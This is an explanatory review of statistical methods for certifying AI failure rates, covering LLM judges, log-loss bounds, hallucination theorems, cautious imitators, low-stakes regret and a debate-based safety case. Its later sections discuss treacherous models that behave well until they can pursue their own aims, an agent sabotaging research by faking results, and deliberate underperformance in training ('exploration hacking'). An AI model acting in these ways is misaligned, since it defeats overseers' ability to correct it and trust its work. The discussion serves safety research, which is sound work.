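It is much more serious when a judge misses a whole kind of failure, and there is evidence that this happens. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found language models generally poor at spotting safety problems in financial advice, though better with explicit content such as violence. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared two judges on the same responses. One, which looked for certain strings of text, labeled fewer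 than 1% of responses as unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. The other, a language model, agreed closely with a human annotator. A company that used the first judge could truthfully certify a very low rate of reported failures.

Sometimes the judge notices a failure, but it isn't counted. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. An automated gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. The gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The zero-failure bound would have put the failure rate below 3%. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model that scored them noted a suspected bug in 125, mostly about the order confirmation. But its scoring form only had categories for intent, brand voice and personalization,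 and the gate didn't use the scores anyway. For defects the gate didn't check for, its miss rate was 100% and its reported failure rate was zero, so the Rogan-Gladen correction becomes zero divided by zero.

Many audits can't measure missed failures. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges did only slightly better than chance, on average, on outputs from jailbreak attacks. But people had labeled only outputs that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, because labeling the rest would have cost too much. Failures that this other judge missed never entered the data. Walter, in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity*, describes the same practice in medicine, where doctors usually confirm only positive results.

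People also disagree about what counts as a failure. *Cohen's kappa*, a common measure of agreement, is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.69 for the two safety experts above and 0.75 for the annotators in *Structured Visual Narratives*. Researchers call these values "substantial", but they still allow a lot of disagreement about rare failures. Suppose two experts each flag 0.1% of answers, and half of the answers that one flags are also flagged by the other. They agree on 99.9% of all answers, but the failure rate is 0.05% if both have to object and 0.15% if one objection is enough. The company has to choose a rule before the test and state it with the result.

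### Combining human and machine labels

Human labels are expensive and machine labels are cheap, so several methods combine a few of the first with many of the second. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced the best known of these. For a failure rate, the estimate is

judge's reported rate on many answers + average of (human label − judge's label) on a few answers

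where a label is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose a judge flags 0.5% of a million answers. People also label 3,000 randomly chosen answers, of which the judge flagged 15, and find that 3 of the 15 are harmful and all the others are fine. The average difference is (3 − 15)/3,000, or −0.4%, so the estimated failure rate is 0.1%. The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, as long as the human labels are correct and come from the same distribution as the rest.

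This works well for removing false alarms but doesn't help much with rare misses. The only evidence about failures the judge overlooks comes from the answers people read. If they read 3,000 and find no overlooked failure, then by the rule of three such failures could still make up 0.1% of all answers. A million machine labels can't lower that figure without a further assumption about the judge. If the 3,000 answers contain no failures of any kind, the human labels alone already give a limit of 0.1%.

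Dorner and colleagues prove a related limit. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In a safety test, this applies whenever the judge mislabels at least as many answers as the assistant gets wrong. For an assistant that fails on 0.1% of prompts, nearly every judge in the studies above would be far too inaccurate to save more than half the labels. *PPI++* (2023) gives less weight to the machine labels when they are uninformative, which prevents a bad judge from making the estimate worse but doesn't remove this limit.

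Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the Rogan-Gladen correction instead and add a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. They also work out when this method beats a direct count that uses the same number of human labels. By their formula, when the failure rate is 0.1%, the judge must be right about 99.9% of the time on both failures and acceptable answers to beat the direct count. At that failure rate, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% already produces about as many false reports as there are real failures. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough to beat a direct count. On an easier benchmark, a judge was.

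Prediction-powered inference needs human labels from the same mix of failures and acceptable answers as the test. The Rogan-Gladen correction allows a different mix, so a tester can use a collection that is rich in failures, but the judge's miss rate and false-alarm rate have to stay the same. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lets these error rates differ between regions of the output space, though the tester still needs some information about the judge in each region.

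A method by Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, comes closest to what the company wants, which is a certificate that the failure rate is below a chosen threshold:

1. People label a small sample, and the tester uses it to estimate the judge's miss rate and false-alarm rate.
2. The tester calculates what the judge would report if the true failure rate were exactly at the threshold.
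3. The judge labels a large sample.
4. The assistant passes if the reported rate is below the calculated one by a margin that allows for chance in both samples.

In simulations with a threshold of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 machine labels, this method was more likely to pass a good model than human labels alone, provided the judge was accurate. Low thresholds are much harder to test. If the judge's miss rate is 10%, its false-alarm rate is 1% and the threshold is 0.1%, it would flag 1.089% of answers from an assistant at the threshold and 1% from an assistant that never fails. To tell these apart, the tester has to know the false-alarm rate very precisely. By the paper's formula, the tester would need about 34,000 human labels to give even a perfect assistant a 50% chance of passing, compared with 3,000 for the direct test. The formula also relies on approximations that Feng and colleagues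 acknowledge may be inaccurate for rare failures.

The company can avoid most of this trouble by having people check every answer the judge flags, which is about 30 answers out of 3,000 if the false-alarm rate is 1%. This removes the false alarms and leaves only the miss rate to account for. If the judge has caught 29 out of 29 comparable failures, and people find nothing wrong with the 30 flagged answers, the company can claim with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.11%. The weak point in this claim is the assumption that the failures are comparable, for the reasons Fiedler's experiment illustrates.

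Correcting for a judge's errors can also produce failure rates that are misleadingly low or even negative. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, the judge gave 3 false alarms in 94 cases, so the method turns any reported rate below 3.2% into zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated one of the error rates for a film catalog from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. A corrected failure rate of zero may only mean that the tester slightly overestimated the false-alarm rate.

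Some methods correct for a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, without measuring the judge's errors directly. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), correcting for length lowered a judge's success rate at picking the best summaries from 52% to 43%, because people also rated the longer summaries higher.

Conformal prediction has the same dependence on labels. If a developer calibrates a system with a judge's labels, the 90% coverage applies to those labels. When 5% of them are wrong, the composition rule guarantees only 85% coverage of the true ones. *Predictive Inference with Weak Supervision* (2022) uses labels that contain only partial information about the truth, and its guarantee covers the partial label instead of the true one. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes another approach, in which the judge can decline difficult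 cases and is guaranteed to agree with people on at least a chosen share of the cases it accepts. If that share is 99%, the 1% on which they disagree could include every real failure.

### Flaws that no available expert can see

All these methods treat some set of human labels as the truth. Suppose 2% of the assistant's answers contain a mistake that neither the judge nor any expert the company can hire would recognize, such as a subtle error in a long calculation. Both would label these answers "acceptable", so there is no difference between their labels for prediction-powered inference to correct. The Rogan-Gladen correction uses a miss rate measured only on failures that the experts recognized, so it also leaves these mistakes out.

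With more data, the estimate gets closer to the rate of failures that the experts can see. An assistant without the hidden mistakes would get exactly the same labels, so these experts can't distinguish the two assistants no matter how many answers they label. The assistant that fails only after 2027 posed a similar problem, but its harmful answers never occurred in the test, whereas here the experts read the harmful answers and approve them.

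Supporters of AI-assisted evaluation reply that people can often confirm a flaw they would never have found. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, give the example of a 50-page proof. Confirming that the whole proof is valid may be infeasible, but if someone alleges that a particular step doesn't follow from the one before, a person can often check that. In their method, AI critics search an answer for errors and have to supply something checkable, such as a counterexample or a failing test case. A panel of models rules on each alleged error, and people decide when the panel isn't unanimous. (There are theoretical results in support of this, from research on debate between AI systems, in which a judge with limited computing power can settle disputes about problems it couldn't solve.)

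Marro and colleagues tried this on mathematics with eight language models. The ranking was stable and correlated well with results on conventional benchmarks. It also stayed consistent when weaker models replaced the people who settled disputes, which suggests that the method can work when the systems under test are more capable than whoever checks them. Another proposal is for the judge to reach a verdict through explicit checks instead of only reading the answer and the context it receives. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys evaluators of this kind.

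Such help could lower the company's miss rate from 100%, and then more prompts would become useful again. If critics and graders together caught 80% of the hidden mistakes, 3,000 answers without a confirmed flaw would limit the rate of such mistakes to 0.125%. But the 80% is hard to establish. A ranking of models doesn't establish it, because critics that miss half of every model's errors may still put the models in the right order. Marro and colleagues write that a confirmed error shows that an answer is wrong, but if the critics find nothing, "we know only that the answer survived scrutiny". They add that the method suits fields where errors leave checkable evidence, which excludes many subjective judgments.

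One way to measure the catch rate is to plant mistakes in the answers and count how many the critics find. If they miss many, that would be a good reason to distrust a clean certificate. A high catch rate is harder to interpret, because whoever planted the mistakes knew how to make them. The mistakes that matter most are ones that nobody at the company knows how to recognize, and they may be harder to find than any the company could plant.

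## What bounds on a language model's log loss imply about its behavior

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and its *log loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was one in eight, the loss is 3 bits (base-2 logarithm) or 2.08 nats (natural logarithm). Log loss avoids the labeling problem because the text itself contains the right answer, so developers can measure it on enormous amounts of text without graders. Learning theorists have proved PAC-style bounds on log loss for models with up to 70 billion parameters, and a company might hope to infer from such a bound that its assistant rarely does harm.

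### How the bounds became non-vacuous

The compression bound requires a loss with a maximum, and log loss has none. A model that gives the next token a probability of zero has an infinite loss. Theorists get around this with *prediction smoothing*, which mixes the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over all V tokens in its vocabulary:

smoothed probability = (1 − α) × model's probability + α/V

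The loss of the smoothed model can't exceed log(V/α).

The bound also requires independent examples, but neighboring tokens depend on each other. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues therefore treated each document as one example when they computed the first non-vacuous bounds for language models in 2023. Their bounds covered heavily compressed versions of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. A sample from the version with the best bound begins "th he the startedt at its, the a more be power". *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) notes that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, and that compressing a model enough to get a useful document-level bound severely degrades it.

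Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count every token as an example. They took the difference between each token's loss and the loss to expect given the preceding text. This difference averages zero whatever came before, and for sequences with that property, *Azuma's inequality* gives the same formula that Hoeffding's inequality gives for independent draws. The m in the compression bound then becomes the number of tokens, which is 1.2 trillion for Amber, the larger of their two datasets. With that many examples, storing each weight of Meta's LLaMA2 models in about 2 bits was enough compression:

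| Parameters | Upper limit on log loss, in bits per token | Upper limit for the chat version |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4.28 | 4.54 |
| 13 billion | 4.52 | 4.77 |
| 70 billion | 6.14 | 6.40 |
| Random guessing | 14.97 | 14.97 |

(The paper's main text gives 6.39 for the 70-billion-parameter model, but the error rates beside that figure match the chat version in the full results.)

A loss of 4.28 bits corresponds to giving the actual next token a probability of about one in 19, compared with one in 32,000 for random guessing. The largest model has the worst bound even though it predicts the data best, because it takes ten times as many bits to describe as the smallest model.

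Finzi and colleagues studied models whose training data grows with their size, at about 20 tokens per parameter, and used a sharper inequality that accounts for how much the losses vary. In their typical example, with 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the measured loss is about 2 nats and the upper limit is about 1.8 nats higher, at 3.8. Guessing uniformly among the tokens would give a loss of about 11 nats. On Pythia, a family of open models, the limit improved as the models grew.

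### What the bounds cover

Both papers limit the same quantity. For every context in the data, imagine drawing the next token again from the true distribution of text, and average the model's expected loss over all these contexts:

(1/m) Σ E[ −log q(Xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ]

Here q is the model's probability, and Xᵢ is the redrawn token. If a document contains the sentence "Yesterday, the weather was nice," the bound covers how well the model would predict the other words that could have followed "Yesterday, the weather was" at that point. It doesn't cover new documents. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that many different tokens could follow most contexts, so a model can't get a good bound by memorizing the data. They also suggest antibody design as a natural application, because biologists start from known sequences and propose changes. Chatbot users, by contrast, mostly write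 prompts that aren't in any dataset.

The model in the guarantee is the compressed and smoothed one. In the example from Finzi and colleagues, the smoothing parameter α comes to about 10%, so the smoothed model picks one token in ten uniformly at random from its whole vocabulary. A reply of 500 tokens would contain about 50 random ones, and nobody would deploy such a model. Without the smoothing, the guarantee no longer holds, because the model might give some of the redrawn tokens a probability close to zero. (Lotfi and colleagues reduce the cost of smoothing by letting α vary from token to token.)

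The chat versions, which are closest to the company's assistant, have bounds on log loss about a quarter of a bit higher than those of the base versions at every size. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning for dialogue makes a model worse at predicting the next token of ordinary text. One would expect this from training a model to answer questions, and it isn't evidence about which version is safer.

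*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) proves a bound for new documents, but it assumes that a particular formula generates the text. Under this formula, no token can be vastly less likely than another. In real text, most tokens have a negligible probability in any given context, and Kong and colleagues point out that their formula can't reproduce this. The assumption therefore excludes very improbable outputs, which matter most for safety.

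Finzi and colleagues concede more generally that bounding log loss on natural text may be less relevant than bounding the difference in quality between natural text and the text a model generates. A company could avoid the problems with contexts, compression and smoothing by measuring its model's log loss on fresh conversations, but that loss might still be less relevant than the quality of the text the model generates.

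### From log loss to the probability of an event

Let p be the distribution of replies in the data and q the distribution of the model's replies. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which also appears in PAC-Bayes bounds, is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) )

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The expected log loss splits into two parts:

expected log loss = entropy of p + KL(p‖q)

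The *entropy* is the loss a perfect predictor would still have, because even it can't know which of several possible words a writer will choose. Nobody knows the entropy of natural text. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coverage Principle* that the divergence can't in general be estimated either, because it depends on the true probabilities. A model with a loss of 2 nats per token might have a divergence of 0.01 nats or 1 nat.

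Suppose that the company somehow learned the divergence D for a whole reply. It wants to limit the probability b that its model gives a certain harmful reply, one that never occurs in the data:

1. Sort all replies into two groups, harmful and harmless. Merging outcomes in this way never increases the divergence.
2. The data gives the two groups probabilities of 0 and 1, and the model gives them b and 1 − b.
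3. The divergence between these two pairs is −ln(1 − b), so −ln(1 − b) ≤ D.
4. Therefore b ≤ 1 − e^(−D).

No tighter limit follows from D alone, because a model that gives the harmful reply with probability b, and otherwise draws its replies from p, has a divergence of exactly −ln(1 − b).

A bound on log loss only weakly limits how often a model gives harmful replies, because log loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to text in the data. If the model gives a harmful reply half the time, every reply in the data becomes half as likely, which adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the loss for the whole reply. For a 500-token reply, that is 0.0014 nats per token, less than a thousandth of a typical per-token loss.

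The divergence for a whole reply is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so small excesses add up:

| Excess loss per token, in nats | Divergence for 500 tokens | Highest possible probability of the harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | Practically 100% |
| 0.01 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.000002 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 0.000000002 | 0.000001 | 1 in a million |

To get its 0.1% limit this way, the company would have to show that its model's loss exceeds the entropy by at most two millionths of a nat per token. The 1.8-nat margin in the example from Finzi and colleagues is about 900,000 times as large. Testing the behavior directly takes 3,000 prompts.

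The divergence is also an average over prompts, so the ε/π rule applies to it. If the overall D is 0.001, the divergence can be as high as 1 on a prompt that makes up 0.1% of traffic, and the limit for that prompt is then 63%.

A high log loss isn't evidence of bad behavior either. Chen and colleagues give the example of a rare outcome that is missing from the training data, so the fitted model gives it a probability of zero. The model's expected log loss is then infinite. But if the outcome's true probability is one in a million, the model's outputs differ from the data only in that one case in a million.

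Even a divergence of zero would mean only that the model imitates its data perfectly. If 2% of the replies in the data contain dangerous advice, so will 2% of the model's replies. *Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) concludes from a PAC-Bayes bound for pretraining that a model which fits its data well also reproduces the harmful text in it.

### Log loss as a predictor of performance

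These calculations describe the worst case. In practice, a model with a lower log loss is usually better at other tasks. Lotfi and colleagues offer evidence that the quantity they bound predicts performance on such tasks. They couldn't redraw tokens from the true distribution of text, so they drew them from LLaMA2-7B and measured how well GPT-2 models of four sizes predicted those tokens. The losses had a correlation of 97.9% with the models' average accuracy on standard tests and 99.1% with their average perplexity.

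The correlations cover only four models, and any two measures that change steadily with size will be highly correlated across them. Perplexity is also just log loss on a different scale. And the correlations are for the estimated loss, not the certified limits. From the smallest GPT-2 to the second largest of the four sizes compared, the limit got worse, from 7.61 to 10.47 bits, while accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 46% to 60%, so a company that chose the model with the lowest limit would have chosen the least accurate one.

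Chen and colleagues studied when log loss fails to predict performance. They consider a system that draws N answers from a model and keeps the best one, which works only if the model gives good answers enough probability. Their measure of this is the *coverage profile*:

Cov_N = Pr over replies y from the data [ p(y)/q(y) ≥ N ]

This is the share of replies that are at least N times as likely in the data as they are from the model, so a low value is good. Chen and colleagues prove that a small divergence implies a small Cov_N:

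Cov_N ≤ D / (ln N − 1)

With the divergence of 5 nats from the table above and N = 1,000, the formula gives a limit of 85%. Lowering the limit to 10% would require about 10²² answers to each prompt.

They then trained models on a graph-reasoning task in which they could measure the divergence. The divergence fell steadily during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted the success rate better than the divergence did, and the version with the lowest divergence was not the best one to use. The final divergence grew in proportion to sequence length, while coverage stayed about the same. So a model can have a large divergence and still perform well with repeated sampling.

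This one artificial task shows that a lower loss can come with worse performance, but not how often log loss misleads developers of commercial models. Chen and colleagues also prove that if some model in the class matches the data distribution exactly, training on log loss tends to produce good coverage even when the divergence is large.

Good coverage wouldn't make an assistant safe, because it concerns only the replies that occur in the data. If Cov_1,000 is zero, the model gives each of those replies more than a thousandth of the probability it has in the data. The model can still put almost 99.9% of its probability on harmful replies that never occur there. This may not matter to someone who draws thousands of answers and can recognize the best one, but a user who gets a single answer can't discard the harmful ones.

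### Why well-fitted models make false statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a lower limit on how often a language model that fits the data well states plausible falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

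Their theorem is about a *base model*, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training. They divide plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training data contains no errors. They then turn the base model into a classifier that labels a statement "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Half of the classifier's test cases are valid statements from the data distribution, and half are errors chosen uniformly at random. The result is

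model's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − |V|/|E| − calibration gap

The *calibration gap* is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements labeled "valid" and the total that the data distribution gives them. The proof adds up the classifier's two kinds of mistakes:

- **Accepted errors.** The model gives each error that the classifier accepts a probability above 1/|E|. If the classifier accepts 30% of all errors, the model therefore states those errors at least 30% of the time.
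- **Rejected valid statements.** If the classifier rejects 30% of the valid statements in the data, the model must give about 30% of its probability to rejected statements, give or take the calibration gap. The valid ones among them get at most 1/|E| each, or |V|/|E| in total, and the rest of the probability goes to errors.

The classifier's error rate is the average of these two shares, which is where the factor of 2 comes from.

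Training that lowers log loss tends to close the calibration gap, because if a model gives the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, scaling that probability down or up reduces the loss. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. When both are small, the model's error rate must be at least about twice the classifier's.

No pattern in the data helps a model guess the birthday of someone it has never read about. For such facts, the theorem leads us to expect that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the base model will be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. The estimate works because the share of facts that occur once in a sample indicates how much the sample has missed. Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). According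 to *Innovation* (2026), that bound becomes vacuous for a large enough collection of text without an added assumption about how the probabilities of different facts compare.

A model can avoid false statements by always answering "I don't know", though its log loss would then be very high. Kalai and colleagues accept this and regard hallucination as inevitable only for base models. They argue that it persists in finished assistants because benchmarks give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so guessing raises a model's score.

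In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and Tian (2025) prove that enough good training data can make the probability of hallucination negligible. They are responding to a different argument, from computability theory, that every language model must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs. Those inputs can be so rare that they hardly matter. Their result is compatible with the birthday estimate, because more data can leave fewer facts that the model has seen only once or never.

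The theorem gives the company reason to expect a base model to make false statements, but it puts no upper limit on how often the finished assistant will make them.

### An upper limit for a cautious imitator

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove an upper limit on unwanted events, but for an unusual kind of learner. Their *imitator* gradually takes over from a *demonstrator*, such as a human employee:

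1. The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' theorem as it watches the demonstrator act.
2. At each step, it keeps only the top models. A model stays if its weight is at least a fraction c of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
3. For each possible action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any of the top models gives to it.
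4. These lowest probabilities add up to less than 1 when the models disagree. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

As long as the true model of the demonstrator is among the top models, the imitator's own probability for an action is never higher than the demonstrator's, so the imitator won't do anything the demonstrator would never do. A bound on log loss can't guarantee this, because KL(p‖q) can stay finite when the model q assigns some probability to an event that is impossible under p. The theorem for the imitator bounds the reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), which would be infinite in that case.

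The chance that the true model ever drops out of the top group is at most c/w, where w is the true model's prior weight. If w is 1% and c is one in 100 million, that chance is at most one in a million.

The guarantee is much weaker for events the demonstrator would rarely cause. If the imitator asks for help with probability θ, an action can be up to 1 + θ times as likely as with the demonstrator alone, and these factors multiply over a long run. With two possible actions, 100 steps, a prior weight of one half for the true model and a 99% chance that this model stays in the top group, the paper's formula gives a limit below 100% only for events with a probability below about 10^(−9,000) under the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues believe that much tighter bounds are possible.

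The method did far better than its bound when Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. There were about half a million possible models of the agent's choices, and a client would leave if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their taste. No client left in any of the 20 runs, and the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, with about 12,000 occasions for a recommendation in each.

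The theorem doesn't require independent examples or an environment that resets after a mistake, so it avoids some of the problems with PAC guarantees for agents. But it requires the true model of the demonstrator to be on the imitator's list, which Cohen and colleagues call infeasible in many settings. Someone also has to estimate that model's prior weight to choose c. The stronger results assume that the world responds to an action the same way whoever chose it. The demonstrator also has to remain available, because the training never ends.

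### Whether ordinary training inherits the limit

The researchers presented this result on an online forum as a *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The *inner alignment problem* is that training may select a model with aims of its own, which behaves well until it has an opportunity to pursue them. The imitator has a defense against such a model, because once the model's predictions depart from what the demonstrator would do, they differ from the true model's, and this difference makes the imitator likely to ask for help.

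One commenter objected that the paper had "assumed the entire inner alignment problem away" by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian reasoner. The commenter withdrew the objection after someone explained that the Bayesian part is the training process, which can select a treacherous model, but still doubted that the result applies to ordinary training. Developers train language models by *stochastic gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts a single set of weights to lower the loss. That is more like keeping only the top model on the list, which leaves no other models whose predictions could disagree with it.

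Other participants suggested training several networks from different random starting points and asking for help when the networks disagree. The commenter replied that large networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike, so they might all make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson found this problem with their 27 separately written programs.

The participants also disagreed about how often the imitator would need help. One described a worst case with N models, only one of them correct, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one unknown decision, all the wrong models would lead to the same disastrous action. On every other decision, one wrong model predicts that the correct action would be a disaster. The imitator can't tell these situations apart, so it has to ask for help every time. The number of questions then grows in proportion to 1/w, and w could be extremely small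 for a realistic model of a human.

The post's author replied that most wrong models would make mistakes early and be ruled out. After that, the number of questions would depend on the weight of the treacherous models relative to the true one. The participant answered that if a treacherous model takes 100 fewer bits to describe than the true model, it starts with 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight. The author expected treacherous models to take more bits, since they have to compute what the demonstrator would do and also determine when to depart from it. Neither had a proof, and nobody in the discussion proved that the bound holds for a network trained in the ordinary way.

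*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) disputes six arguments that advanced imitators could cause human extinction, including one about treacherous models. But developers usually also train an assistant with reinforcement learning, so the finished assistant is more than an imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual penalty for moving away from the base model, measured by KL divergence, is unreliable for an advanced agent when the base model is a Bayesian predictor of someone trustworthy. Such a predictor gives some probability to many things that person would never do. If the base model gives a certain kind of reply once in a million times, an assistant can give it every time with a KL divergence of only ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, which is less than 0.03 nats per token over a 500-token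 reply.

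## When a bound on the failure rate is enough for safety

Suppose the company's 0.1% limit is correct, its traffic doesn't change and its graders miss nothing. Whether 0.1% is low enough still depends on how much people use the system and what a failure costs:

expected harm = failure rate × number of uses × average cost per failure

Suppose two systems both fail 0.1% of the time. One answers refund requests, and a wrong answer costs $5 to fix. The other decides whether to open a valve in a chemical plant, and a wrong decision causes an explosion.

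| | Refund system | Valve system |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Uses per day | 1 million | 10 |
| Cost per failure | $5 | $1 billion |
| Expected harm per day | $5,000 | $10 million |
| Chance of at least one failure in a year | Practically 100% | 97% |

The refund system's owner can treat the $5,000 as a running cost and use the errors to improve the system. But a single failure of the valve system would blow up the plant, so its owner needs to limit the chance of any failure at all. To keep that chance below 1% over ten years, the failure rate has to be below about one in 3.6 million. Showing this would take about 11 million tests without a failure.

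The average cost per failure can also be misleading. If 999 of every 1,000 failures cost $5 each and the other costs $10 million, the average is about $10,000. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the $10 million failure happens about once in a million uses, so a test of 3,000 prompts will almost certainly miss it. A limit on the failure rate therefore gives a limit on harm only if we also know how bad the worst failure could be.

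### Low-stakes settings

In 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a setting in which good average behavior is enough. A situation is *low-stakes* if a small number of decisions can't matter much, so people only care how the system behaves on average over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the model. This describes the refund system, but not a system that could seize resources or corrupt its own training before anyone retrained it.

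In a low-stakes setting, developers can keep training the model on the decisions it actually faces. Christiano's target is for the total loss, compared with what an aligned model would have achieved, to be within

O(ρk√T)

- T is the number of decisions.
- ρ (rho) is the most that any single decision can matter, assuming that the system makes aligned decisions from then on.
- k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. The developer can use the data from one decision only k decisions later.
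- O(…) means "at most a constant times", where the constant doesn't depend on T.

Learning theorists call this kind of shortfall *regret*. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average regret per decision shrinks toward zero.

For the refund system, one can treat a whole day's answers as a single decision. The most a day can cost, ρ, is $5 million, and the company retrains every night, so k is 1. If the hidden constant is also 1, the regret over a year is at most $5 million × √365, or about $96 million, which equals the cost of about 19 days on which every answer is wrong. Over four years the limit is about 38 such days, so the limit on average daily regret is half as large. For the valve system, ρ is the loss of the plant, and a limit equal to the loss of several plants is useless. Christiano makes the general point that the bound is meaningful only if ρk is small compared with everything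 at stake.

The argument for the target goes as follows:

1. Start with an aligned model making every decision, and swap in the real model's decisions one at a time, in order. The total regret is the sum of the losses from these swaps.
2. Each loss compares the real model's output with an aligned model's output on an input that actually came up. With a perfect objective, developers can train the model to reduce exactly this difference.
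3. Gradient descent, applied to one decision after another, has a total regret that grows only as √T, provided that the loss is convex.

Unlike a PAC guarantee, this argument doesn't require the test distribution to match the deployment distribution. If the inputs change, the model may do badly until retraining restores its performance, but by assumption this does little harm.

The gap is in step 3. A *convex* loss is shaped like a single bowl, so moving downhill always leads to the lowest point. A neural network's loss isn't convex as a function of its weights, and Christiano acknowledges that theorists can usually prove little about gradient descent in such cases. He still expects a similar bound to hold relative to the best model that training can find, because whatever makes training imperfect would hold back an aligned model too. This expectation is reasonable but unproven. Step 2 is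 also an idealization, because the consequences of some decisions only become clear years later.

Christiano considers a small number of catastrophic errors the harder problem. Developers have to anticipate a catastrophic decision because they can't wait for one to happen and then train on it. Christiano wrote that researchers could define the low-stakes problem precisely but didn't quite know how to formulate the one about catastrophes. He also warned that low stakes don't guarantee safety, because if people can't understand what their AI systems are doing, things can get worse through thousands of steps that each look unimportant.

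### An error limit inside a safety case

A *safety case* is a step-by-step argument that a system is safe for a particular use, with evidence for each step. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It addresses the risk that the agent sabotages this research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data center for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data center.

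The developers train the agent by *debate*. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, a simulation of a human judge picks the winner, and the winner gets the reward. The hope is that honest answers win. The safety case makes four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing its policy.
2. Near any such equilibrium, the share of wrong answers is at most ε′.
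3. Further training during use keeps the share below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. With an error rate of at most ε, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

ε plays the same role here as in the company's claim, but it doesn't come from counting failures in a sample. The agent may be better at research than its judges, so nobody could count its failures reliably. Buhl and colleagues instead want to derive the limit from a proof about the debate game and from evidence that human judgments aren't systematically wrong.

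The limit is useful in claim 4 because effective sabotage would take a certain number of bad actions, Z, which a company could compare with the number it expects in a run. Buhl and colleagues give no values, but suppose a run has 10,000 actions, ε is 0.1% and Z is 50. The agent then takes at most ten bad actions per run on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of 50 or more is below one in 10¹⁸.

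They also give a version of the claim in terms of regret:

O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

The added term grows in proportion to T, because retraining doesn't remove errors that the debate fails to catch. For the refund system with an ε′ of 0.1%, this term comes to $5,000 a day, the same as in the table above.

Claim 1 depends on the agent not deliberately underperforming in training. An agent that wants to hide a good counterargument from the developers could avoid using it, and training can't reward a move the agent never makes. The debaters' results would then level off, as they would at an equilibrium, but the limit ε′ would not apply. Buhl and colleagues call this *exploration hacking* and concede that nobody knows how to rule it out robustly. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back.

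With current techniques, they conclude, the whole argument is "not that strong". It does show which evidence is missing.

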